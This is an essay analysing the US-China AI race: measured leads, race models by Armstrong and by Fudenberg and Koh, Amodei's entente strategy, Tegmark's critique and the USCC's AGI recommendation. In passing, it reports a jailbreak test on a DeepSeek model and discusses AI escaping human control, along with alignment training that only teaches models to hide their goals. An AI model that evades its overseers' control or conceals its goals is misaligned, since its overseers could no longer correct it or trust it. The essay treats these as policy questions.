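The leads that researchers measured in 2026 were much closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his 24. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in general ability. Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The gap was wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

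*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, a leading American AI company, puts the present American lead at "at least several months" and argues that tighter chip controls and action against copying might extend it to 12 to 24 months. The table applies a six-month safety delay to each figure, assuming no further leaks.

| Source of the figure | Lead in months | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|
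| *Situational Awareness*, healthy lead | 24 | 18 |
| *Situational Awareness*, tight race | 2 | −4 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 | −2 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | 0 to 1 |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 | −2 to 1 |
| Anthropic, possible future lead | 12 to 24 | 6 to 18 |

The measured gaps already reflect past theft and imitation, so an estimate of the lead should subtract only new losses. The measurements also compare publicly available models, whereas Aschenbrenner worries about a race between the best models each country has. American companies withhold some of theirs, which makes the true gap larger. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. But Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have also begun withholding their best models, which would make the gap smaller.

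The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Other measures don't convert into months. MeriTalk, reporting on Stanford's AI Index, gives the best American model a lead of 2.7% over the best Chinese one in March 2026, but a gap that small can take a few weeks to close or much longer.

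None of these figures measures how long China would need to catch up if America stopped, because much of China's progress may depend on American progress. Chinese companies can draw on that progress through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights, so guarding the weights doesn't prevent it. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close through talent, large-scale distillation and ways around chip controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells models that distillation can copy.

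Published research and departing employees also spread ideas. Lawfare argues that when a leader speeds up, its discoveries often help competitors catch up. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. A secret national project could close several of these routes, since it would not publish its methods or sell its best model. It would also give up the revenue that pays for private AI development, unless the government replaced that money.

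### Models of a race

Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much caution a lead allows. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known attempt. In its model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

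Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. To win, the second team must set its safety level below the leader's by at least *d*, so its AI would work with probability *s* − *d* at best. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. It has no reason to take the extra risk as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which is true up to

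*s* = *d* / *e*

In this model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. A lead of 1 is so large that a rival couldn't overcome it even by dropping every precaution. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.4 lowers the chance to 60%. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a larger lead allows more caution. But halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. Aschenbrenner writes that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all," which is close to an enmity of 1. If a campaign for a national project persuades both countries to think this way, the leader will need a larger lead to be equally safe.

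Armstrong and colleagues also found that fewer teams usually make the race safer, which favors Aschenbrenner's merger of the laboratories. Surprisingly, they found that more information can make the race more dangerous, because a leader that can see its rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that range from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

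In their model, each team makes a single choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other, and they get a different result about information. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because one can build a lead before the other reacts. This second model seems more realistic for a contest that lasts years, and its result counts against a secret project.

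In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. If the risk is high enough, the leader goes somewhat past the safe point, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up; if the risk is low, both firms race. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China. If it does, a lead gives safety knowledge time to catch up only when the leading government takes the danger seriously enough to pause.

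Gan's model of two countries suggests that the simple subtraction is too pessimistic about one thing. A rival advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the rival has less and less left to learn, so it slows down as it gets close. In the main example, a leader that is six months ahead can halt for 12 months before the rival catches up. How far the catch-up time exceeds the calendar lag depends on *u*, the rival's progress from imitation divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt:

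Catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

This ratio has to be 1.5 for a four-month lead to survive a six-month halt, which requires about 58% of the rival's progress to come from the leader. A two-month lead needs a ratio of 3, and so about 94%. The first share is plausible if China relies heavily on distillation, and the second is very high, but nobody has measured the actual share. Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much imitation it would require, so the model isn't evidence that American companies have that long.

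Under the same assumptions, the leader loses less of its lead by slowing down than by stopping. It could take almost 47 months instead of 18 and still finish first, because the rival's own research would run at only about 13% of the leader's full speed. But Gan finds that some domestic safety rules increase the danger to the world while reducing the danger from the leader's own AI. These rules slow the leader near the end, when the rival can catch up and both countries have highly capable systems.

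A country's lead is also shared among several competing companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three laboratories that race with three that follow a common limit on research. The racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan takes from the same scenario as an upper case. Under the common limit, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, so American companies would need to coordinate to use an American lead for safety. Even then, they couldn't safely take 69 months while China went at full speed, because in Gan's other paper the leader loses its place if it takes longer than about 47 months.

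All of these models cover the leader's caution in more detail than the follower's. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. A game with volunteers is weak evidence about how governments would behave, but a large American lead might make China more reckless, and an AI that escaped Chinese control could harm Americans too.

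### Whether a leader would spend its lead

Gideon Futerman, later a co-author of *The Manhattan Trap*, argued in 2024 that a national project could not easily slow down. To get the money and emergency powers for it, officials would have to convince Congress and the public that the nation's survival depends on AI, a process that securitization theory calls "securitizing" an issue. To pause and use the lead for safety, they would then have to convince the same people that it was fine to wait.

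A government may also fail to notice that it is ahead. In the late 1950s, American defense officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a huge military buildup. As the journalist Garrison Lovely recounts in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. This episode and the Manhattan Project, which continued after Germany fell out of the race, are decent evidence for Futerman's objection. A secret AI project could repeat the mistake. Researchers can measure today's gap because companies sell their models, but they couldn't if both governments classified their best ones.

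Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, even though Chinese laboratories were perhaps just months behind. That is close to the situation in which Aschenbrenner expects everyone to race "no holds barred." The model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself, and with access to it, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The limited release is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's view, and he was too pessimistic if he meant that no company would hold anything back.

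The sacrifice was fairly small, though. Anthropic's partners could still use the model, and limiting access to one model doesn't stop research on the next. Limiting access is also much easier than halting an intelligence explosion for six months.

Public statements from the industry suggest that its leaders don't want to slow down alone. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among several leading laboratories in several countries. Anthropic wouldn't need that agreement if a lead of a few months gave a company enough time to slow down. Its position makes more sense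 if the present lead is too short for that. Aschenbrenner could accept this, since he wants a lead of two years.

### After the race is won

In a comment that Obsolete reprinted in full, the essayist Gwern supposed that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China and asked, "Then what?" Gwern argues that once America shows what it has, China and others will know that AGI is possible and will have every reason to hurry. In the meantime, the United States could hack Chinese AI programs, ask the United Nations to ban them, bomb them, sell China a license, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until Chinese AGI arrives. Gwern does not consider asking the AGI for a better idea to be a plan, because it may only suggest something on this list that the government is unwilling to do.

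Mateusz doubts that the government would be willing to attack China to stay ahead. The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in the 1950s and did not attack Moscow to keep its lead. Hacking would be less drastic, but Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, took years to prepare, and China has many more skilled people to defend its systems than Iran had. Superintelligence might make such attacks much easier, but with a smaller advantage, the United States might be stronger for only a year or two and then face an equally armed and angrier rival.

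In Gan's model, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first to finish can end the danger from both programs, and a 79% chance if the second country carries on until it finishes too. The risk is higher in the second case because the leader's extra safety work doesn't make a less careful rival's AI safe.

Aschenbrenner's answer is the deal in his sixth premise, which China would accept because it would see that it had lost. But a delay for safety work would shrink the lead that is supposed to convince China of this. After a six-month delay, a 24-month lead would still be 18 months, but a seven-month lead would be only one month, and China would have little reason to believe that it had lost. It might do better to hold out or try to steal the weights. If the United States negotiated before the delay, it would have to offer safety rules before it had done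 the work to know which rules were needed.

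## Dario Amodei's coalition of democracies and the replies to it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants democracies to get far enough ahead of China to offer it a deal, but he would leave building AI to private companies. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mostly describes what AI could do for medicine, poverty and work. He avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", which he pictures as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects it to improve health almost by its nature, but sees no such tendency toward peace or democracy, because it would also make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He therefore thinks democracies will have to fight for the outcome they want.

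His "current guess" at how to do this is the "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the think tank RAND. It has four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, builds more powerful systems quickly, and keeps chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.
2. The coalition uses its lead, which may be only temporary, to gain "robust military superiority". Amodei calls this the stick.
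3. It offers the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries if they support its efforts to promote democracy. This is the carrot, and he compares it to Atoms for Peace.
4. Its worst adversaries become so isolated that they are better off taking the same bargain. They give up competing with the democracies, receive the benefits, and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

Amodei hopes the result will be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, leaving the United States without an equal, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama was arguing that liberal democracy had won for good. Amodei concedes that Fukuyama's prediction hasn't come true and that American officials were wrong to think trade would make China more liberal. The conditions of 1991 didn't last, but he later argued that a country's lead in AI might, because AI can help build better AI.

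### Comparison with Aschenbrenner

| Question | Aschenbrenner | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it? | One laboratory, in which the leading companies merge and work with the government | Separate private companies, in close cooperation with democratic governments |
| Who commands it? | Federal officials in a chain of command that ends with the president | No answer in 2024; in 2026, companies and governments that check each other |
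| What do allies get? | Close allies share the work, and others get the peaceful benefits | The benefits; from 2026, also chips and a common defense |
| What does China get? | Safety from attack and a share of the benefits, if it accepts limits on superintelligence | The benefits, if it stops competing with the democracies |

Amodei's offer to China resembles Aschenbrenner's, but it would probably require the Chinese government to give up more. Aschenbrenner would accept countries that are not democracies and promise to leave them alone. Amodei asks members to support the spread of democracy, and soon afterward describes how AI could bring down dictators. He imagines everyone carrying an AI that no government could block or censor, a version of Srđa Popović, the activist who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. A ruling party that expects the bargain to end its rule has little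 reason to accept it, even in exchange for better medicine.

Mateusz treats both men as wanting a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage big enough to allow complete world domination. This seems too strong for Amodei, since a coalition that dominated the world completely would not need to offer other countries incentives. Mateusz also notes, fairly, that Amodei is more specific than most advocates of a race about what to do with a lead.

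In the 2024 essay, Amodei is much less specific about who would be in command. Military superiority requires armed forces that use the technology, but he doesn't discuss what should happen if a company and its government disagree about how to use it. Aschenbrenner's case for a government project is largely about that question.

Two months after Amodei's essay, a similar proposal came from the policy establishment. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a report for the Hoover Institution, has four authors: Philip Zelikow, who directed the 9/11 Commission; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; Eric Schmidt, once chief executive of Google; and Jason Matheny, president of RAND. They start from defense, asking what the United States would need if hostile states or groups had the most dangerous AI. They want the government to be able to assess advanced models itself, and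 to prepare its defenses with allies while democracies keep the advantage. The report is more cautious than Amodei's essay, with more about threats and less about the lasting triumph of liberal democracy. It isn't entirely independent support for him, because RAND supplied the name of his strategy, and Cuéllar and Matheny later commented on drafts of his 2026 policy essay.

### DeepSeek and the case for chip controls

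In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled a leading American one at a lower cost. Shares in Nvidia fell about 17%, and many people concluded that American limits on chip sales to China had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the model R1 was built on came close to American models seven to ten months older. He wrote that it was cheaper, but that the cost of a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, so the saving was expected. The difference, in his view, was that a Chinese company had been the first to show it.

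DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but not easily $10 billion or $100 billion, so he considered export controls the most important influence on whether the world became "bipolar" or "unipolar". If China got the chips, the world would be bipolar, and even equal AI would favor China because it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. Otherwise the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, and America and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He added in a footnote that China should still enjoy the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

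That argument is about power, but Amodei made the argument about safety the next month in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He supposed that the United States was two years ahead and could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. These are Aschenbrenner's figures, and the same subtraction applies. But Amodei was clearer than Aschenbrenner about how to get the lead. He wanted most of it to come from export controls, which leave more time to be careful, though he thought "some amount of acceleration" would also be necessary.

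In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei also said that a law could bind all the laboratories, which would let them pause together without merging. He added that even the threat of such a law makes irresponsible companies behave better. The law couldn't bind China, so this approach would rely on both regulation at home and a lead over China, but the government wouldn't have to own or run anything. Aschenbrenner objects that regulation is too slow, and Amodei has come to share the worry. In 2026 he compared AI and American politics to Tolkien's Hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, a talking tree that takes a whole day to say hello.

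### The strategy in 2026

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the one Anthropic wants, AI abilities that appear in America in 2028 don't reach China until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, China puts them to use faster, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic expects a close race to be bad for safety, and it adds that governments would hesitate to regulate.

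There is some evidence that a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. However, these figures are about misuse and provide little evidence about whether anyone in either country could control a superintelligence.

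In the good scenario the American lead "is growing", so nobody seems to be using it for safety in the way Amodei described to ChinaTalk. The company says the lead would give "breathing room" to set rules and norms, and more influence over safety in China. Less pressure to rush is worth having, but it is a smaller benefit than a six-month pause, and it depends on American companies not racing each other.

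Neither the DeepSeek essay nor the 2028 paper asks the government to take control of AI development. Anthropic's three requests in 2026 are for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI. Amodei goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He wants outside experts to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He compares this system to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but does not build them. On Cheng's scale, his proposal counts as permission, which is well short of a national project.

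Amodei allows that AI may come to look less like an airplane and more like weapons-grade nuclear material, perhaps soon, and that stricter measures might then be necessary. He doesn't say whether these would include public ownership. He worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and wants checks on both. This is his clearest difference from Aschenbrenner, who would rather leave control of AI with the government.

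The June essay also details the coalition, whose members would trade chips freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules and drug approvals, and produce drones, cyberdefenses and classified computing for their common defense. Each would keep authority over its own affairs, but all would have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei would start with democracies and then admit any country that met the standards, ideally until the coalition included the whole world.

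Those standards would bind the United States as well. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei wrote in an earlier essay, from January 2026, that democracies should use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". By June his safeguards included a ban on autonomous weapons in domestic policing, an off switch that courts or a legal panel could control, and an end to government purchases of bulk data about Americans from private companies. The United States, the coalition's leading member, might not have qualified at the time, since American law still permitted those purchases and Amodei's company was in court with the Pentagon over the military's terms for using its models.

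Current Affairs, an American political magazine, calls the picture of good democracies against bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". That criticism is unfair to the 2026 version, which also sets conditions for the democracies. But Amodei doesn't explain who would enforce them on the country with the most chips.

### Could 1991 last?

In 2025 a writer on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, criticized what Aschenbrenner calls "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. The writer, whose background was in international relations, counted Amodei's proposal for a unipolar world as a version of this view and was struck by how casually he had made it. Scholars have argued for decades about whether the world is safer with one dominant power, two or several.

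The history of the 1990s is a problem for Amodei's "eternal 1991". The United States had never been so far ahead of other states, yet it withdrew from Somalia, did little about Russia's war in Chechnya, and could not keep India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Amodei could answer that Washington didn't care enough about these things to use its full strength. That is true, but it supports the critic's argument, because countries fight most of their wars for limited aims and with limited effort, so a stronger country often doesn't get what it wants. His better answer is that the coalition could offer far more this time, since no one in 1998 could offer India a cure for most diseases.

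Dominance also requires more than weapons. After 1945 the United States had institutions that other countries considered legitimate, trade they depended on, and alliances they had reasons to keep. An overwhelming American lead in AI could weaken those ties by frightening its allies. The critic cites China and the Soviet Union, which were allies in the 1950s and bitter opponents in the 1960s. If those ties broke, the United States might have only threats left to make other countries follow its safety rules.

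A temporary lead may be especially bad. According to power transition theory, war is most likely when a rising state is catching up with the dominant one, as Germany was before 1914. Amodei's coalition seeks a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". If China then closed the gap, the world would enter the period that is most dangerous under the theory, with better weapons on both sides. The theory is controversial, and a lead that sustained itself would avoid the problem. Whether a lead would sustain itself depends on whether there is a sharp break between very capable AI and superintelligence. Without one, China could be slightly behind and still do most of what Amodei fears. The critic accepted that an American victory would be better than a Chinese one if there is such a break, but expected an all-out race in that case, with very little time for diplomacy.

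The critic wanted to keep export controls and agreed with Amodei about the Chinese government's record. Controls can coexist with cooperation. Since 1985 a group of countries has restricted exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons, yet China remains a large part of the world's biotechnology trade. The critic wanted the threat defined more narrowly. The reaction to DeepSeek, for example, was mostly about its being Chinese, when the more lasting danger might be that anyone can download a powerful model and remove its safeguards.

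### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, doubts the assumption behind these objections that people will still be in charge. *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his reply to Amodei, appeared in the same month as the original essay. He reads "scaling quickly" as a polite phrase for racing to AGI. He argues that if the West races, China will too, and both will cut corners. An ordinary arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a suicide race because both lose if either one finishes, since the winner has built something it can't control. He expects an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother.

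All of this assumes that we are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Tegmark argues that most alignment work has taught models not to say bad things, as one might teach a Nazi to hide his opinions, and has done little to change their goals. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He reasoned that a company with a secret plan would want its competitors to have it too, because if it lost the race, it would want the winner's AI to stay under control.

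A small calculation shows how much depends on the premise. Let *p* be the chance that the first AGI escapes human control. Let the value of a controlled AGI be 1 in democratic hands and a lower value, *a*, in Chinese hands, and let the value of losing control be 0. Let *w* be the value of a world in which nobody builds AGI for now.

- If the democracies are certain to win, racing is worth 1 − *p*.
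- If they stop and China doesn't, the result is worth *a*(1 − *p*), which is lower.
- If both sides stop, the result is worth *w*, which is better than winning whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *w*.

With *w* at 0.5, a mutual halt is better than certain victory once *p*, the chance of losing control, passes 50%. Tegmark seems to put that chance far higher. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* put Amodei's estimate of catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and guessed that he considered permanent authoritarianism much more likely if nobody acted to prevent it. With *p* at 25%, a halt is better only if *w* is above 0.75. The calculation favors racing too much, since victory isn't certain and a race probably makes AGI more dangerous. Even so, stopping alone is worse than winning at any *p* below 1. Tegmark quotes the film *WarGames*, "the only winning move is not to play", and another commenter objected that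 the winning move is agreement.

Tegmark thinks the agreement could come about without much trust. Each country would adopt safety standards in its own interest, as countries do for medicines. They would allow "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, and forbid AGI until its makers could show in numbers that it was safe. Regulators already require a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001% per hour. Once America and China each had these AI standards, they would have a reason to press other countries to adopt them.

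The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a country that approves a bad drug mostly harms its own citizens and gains no military advantage. But a government that trusted its scientists to control AGI would see a large advantage in letting them continue, so self-interest would lead it to adopt Tegmark's rules only if its officials already shared his doubt that AGI can be controlled. And because he defines tool AI as controllable, regulators would still face the original problem of determining which systems can be controlled.

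This gives Amodei his best answer. He told ChinaTalk that two rival superpowers would give up the technology, or pause, only if they had overwhelming evidence that it threatened them both. He took the existing arguments seriously but thought they were nowhere near strong enough, and he told people who want a pause that producing the evidence should be their "number one task". Until someone does, he can argue that a coalition that stopped would leave China to develop the technology without it, while holding China back would give the coalition time to study the danger and something to bargain with.

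This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects an agreement now, but it doesn't defend "scaling quickly", which leaves less time to gather evidence. The coalition could secure its supply chain, deny chips to China and still build more slowly. That would keep most of the entente strategy while dropping the part Tegmark objects to most.

In that February 2025 interview, Amodei expected to learn a great deal about the danger within a year to 18 months. By June 2026, he considered the evidence of AI's risks undeniable, above all in cybersecurity, and thought serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". He proposed binding domestic tests and a coalition to "contain and outcompete" the governments that stayed committed to repression.

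## The congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

A month after Amodei's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) formally recommended to Congress that the United States race China to AGI. Congress created the commission in October 2000. The party leaders in the House and Senate each appoint three of its 12 members, who hold hearings, receive classified briefings and report to Congress every year. The commission can't fund a program or order an agency to start one, and Congress doesn't have to respond to its recommendations.

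USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated November 19, 2024, contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners marked as the most important. In the first of the ten, the commission asks Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The second would end a customs exemption for packages worth less than $800. All 12 members voted for the report as a whole, so the vote shows that none of them objected to the AGI proposal enough to hold up the rest, but not that all 12 thought AGI was near.

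The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (MeriTalk quoted this at the time with "usurp" in place of "surpass".) Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete that a system that is only as good as people meets the first part of this definition but not the second. Most writers would call a system that met the second part superintelligence. Under this definition, two officials could look at the same AI model and disagree about whether the program had succeeded, whereas the test in July 1945 left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had built a bomb.

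### Multiyear contracts and the DX rating

Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, so an agency can't easily promise a company that it will still be buying in five years. The commission wants Congress to give the executive branch funding and "broad multiyear contracting authority" for AI, cloud and data-center companies. A company with a long contract could borrow against it to build a data center that takes years to pay for itself. Congress already allows such contracts for warships and aircraft.

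The commission also wants the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items that AI development needs. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the Defense Production Act authorizes, the government can rate an order DO or DX. A company must fill DO orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before both. The Pentagon reserves DX for a short list of programs, such as nuclear missiles.

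Suppose a manufacturer can deliver 1,000 servers this month. A cloud company has ordered 800, the Air Force has ordered 300 with a DO rating, and the AGI program orders 600 with a DX rating. The manufacturer must deliver the program's 600 and then the Air Force's 300, which leaves 100 for the cloud company, even if it ordered first. The manufacturer passes the program's rating on to its suppliers, so companies that make memory and cooling equipment have to put the program first too. The cloud company can't sue over the delay, because the law protects suppliers that comply.

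The rating would be powerful, but it would only change which customers are supplied first, without increasing the supply. It also has no legal force in Taiwan, where TSMC made nearly all of the most advanced AI chips when the commission wrote. The commission asks for the rating on "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could include almost anything from chips to electrical transformers. If every AI company's orders carried the rating, it wouldn't determine which of those orders came first, and other defense programs would have to wait for all of them.

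The commission's proposal falls under contract and partnership on Cheng's scale of government control. It counts as a national project because the government would choose the goal and the pace, but the companies would stay separate and private. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch".

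The commission's recommendation also doesn't specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the program. It doesn't mention protecting model weights or making AGI safe, though both were central to Aschenbrenner's case. It also doesn't mention that some people considered AGI dangerous even in American hands.

### A race the United States was winning

The recommendation comes from a USCC chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The chapter's findings on AI are fairly reassuring for American readers.

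| Part of the competition | Who was ahead in 2024 | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and its partners | Chinese companies trailed by about five years in mass production of leading-edge logic chips |
| Computing power and cloud | The United States | Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 67% of the world cloud market, and China's three largest providers about 8% |
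| AI models | The United States | Engineers and executives put China at least one or two years behind |
| Data | Neither | Each country had advantages, though forecasters expected China to generate more data by 2025 |

By June 2024 some analysts thought the best models from the Chinese companies Baidu and Zhipu were about as good as GPT-4, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 more than a year earlier. The commission also describes a requirement that handicaps Chinese companies. Before releasing a chatbot, they have to give the government 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the chatbot will refuse to answer, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

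The recommendation is consistent with these findings, since a country can be ahead and still want to move faster, especially if its leaders think the first to finish wins everything. But the findings don't justify emergency measures. The case for a crash program needs another basis, such as what AGI would do or what China might be hiding, and the commission doesn't make either argument in the recommendation.

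The chapter also gives some reasons to doubt that a national program would work. It says that China's state-directed system produces the inefficiencies of central planning, and it cites researchers who found that most of the government's investment funds fall short because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and incompetent management. It describes Project 596, the effort behind China's first atomic bomb, as part of a long history of "techno-nationalism". The chapter does credit later Chinese programs with successes, including a supercomputer that was once the world's fastest. But the recommendation doesn't explain how an American program would avoid the failures.

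### Where the idea came from

Kuiken told Axios that he had put the idea "on the table". He had told the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone thought. He wanted the United States to act decisively and reach AGI first.

This is a reasonable argument for watching China closely and taking some precautions. It is a weaker argument for a race because it applies whatever China does. Evidence of a Chinese program would justify an American one, and a lack of evidence could mean the program is secret. The commission reasoned the same way about quantum computing a year later, but made its assumption explicit. In USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), it wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build a quantum computer that can break codes and is probably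 hiding its best work.

DeepSeek's R1 model came out two months after the 2024 report, and Axios asked whether it had made the commissioners feel more urgency. The release partly supports Kuiken, since it surprised many Americans, but it came from a private company that let anyone download its model, which is close to the opposite of a secret state program. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said the news was well timed because the new administration was considering tighter export controls.

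Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken answered, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That is a good answer to the question of which government should have AGI, but it doesn't help with a system that neither government can control. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to confront them, but he didn't suggest slowing the program because of them. Schriver wasn't worried by the administration's dislike of regulation and expected it to accept some rules over time. He would worry more if America were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

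Aschenbrenner may have influenced commissioners who read his essays, which had appeared five months before the proposal and had many readers in Washington. Both plans would work through contracts with private companies, and the DX rating belongs to the same law that Aschenbrenner thought the government might use to claim computing power. But the only direct account of where the idea came from is Kuiken's, and he didn't mention Aschenbrenner. The recommendation doesn't cite Aschenbrenner, and neither does the chapter's discussion of chips, computing power and cloud services. The chapter draws on a February 1, 2024 hearing, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), which Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, helped to lead. The hearing took place four months before *Situational Awareness* appeared, so no witness could have cited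 the essays.

### The claim that China was racing

On the day the commission published its report, Helberg told Reuters, "China is racing towards AGI." The think tank CNAS, where Helberg was a fellow, posted an excerpt of the story (CNAS, 2024). Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces.

Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. He wrote in Obsolete that AGI comes up only a handful of times, always in the recommendation to race for it. He also found mistakes that a specialist would have caught. The commission refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a "closed model" when it is a company. These mistakes suggest that few people who knew much about AI checked the text before it went to Congress, though they aren't evidence about China.

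Americans most often cite the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan as evidence of China's intentions. The plan came out two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat the best Chinese player at the board game Go, a defeat that Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment". Its goal was for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Lovely puts the plan's target for the size of China's AI industry at about $190 billion in today's money, and compares it with a 2030 market forecast of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. On those numbers, China could meet its target and still have the smaller industry. This looks like an ambitious industrial policy, and a government that expected a machine able to do all intellectual work would presumably have set a higher target.

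But the plan is weak evidence for either side. It predates large language models, and a government can change its goals in seven years.

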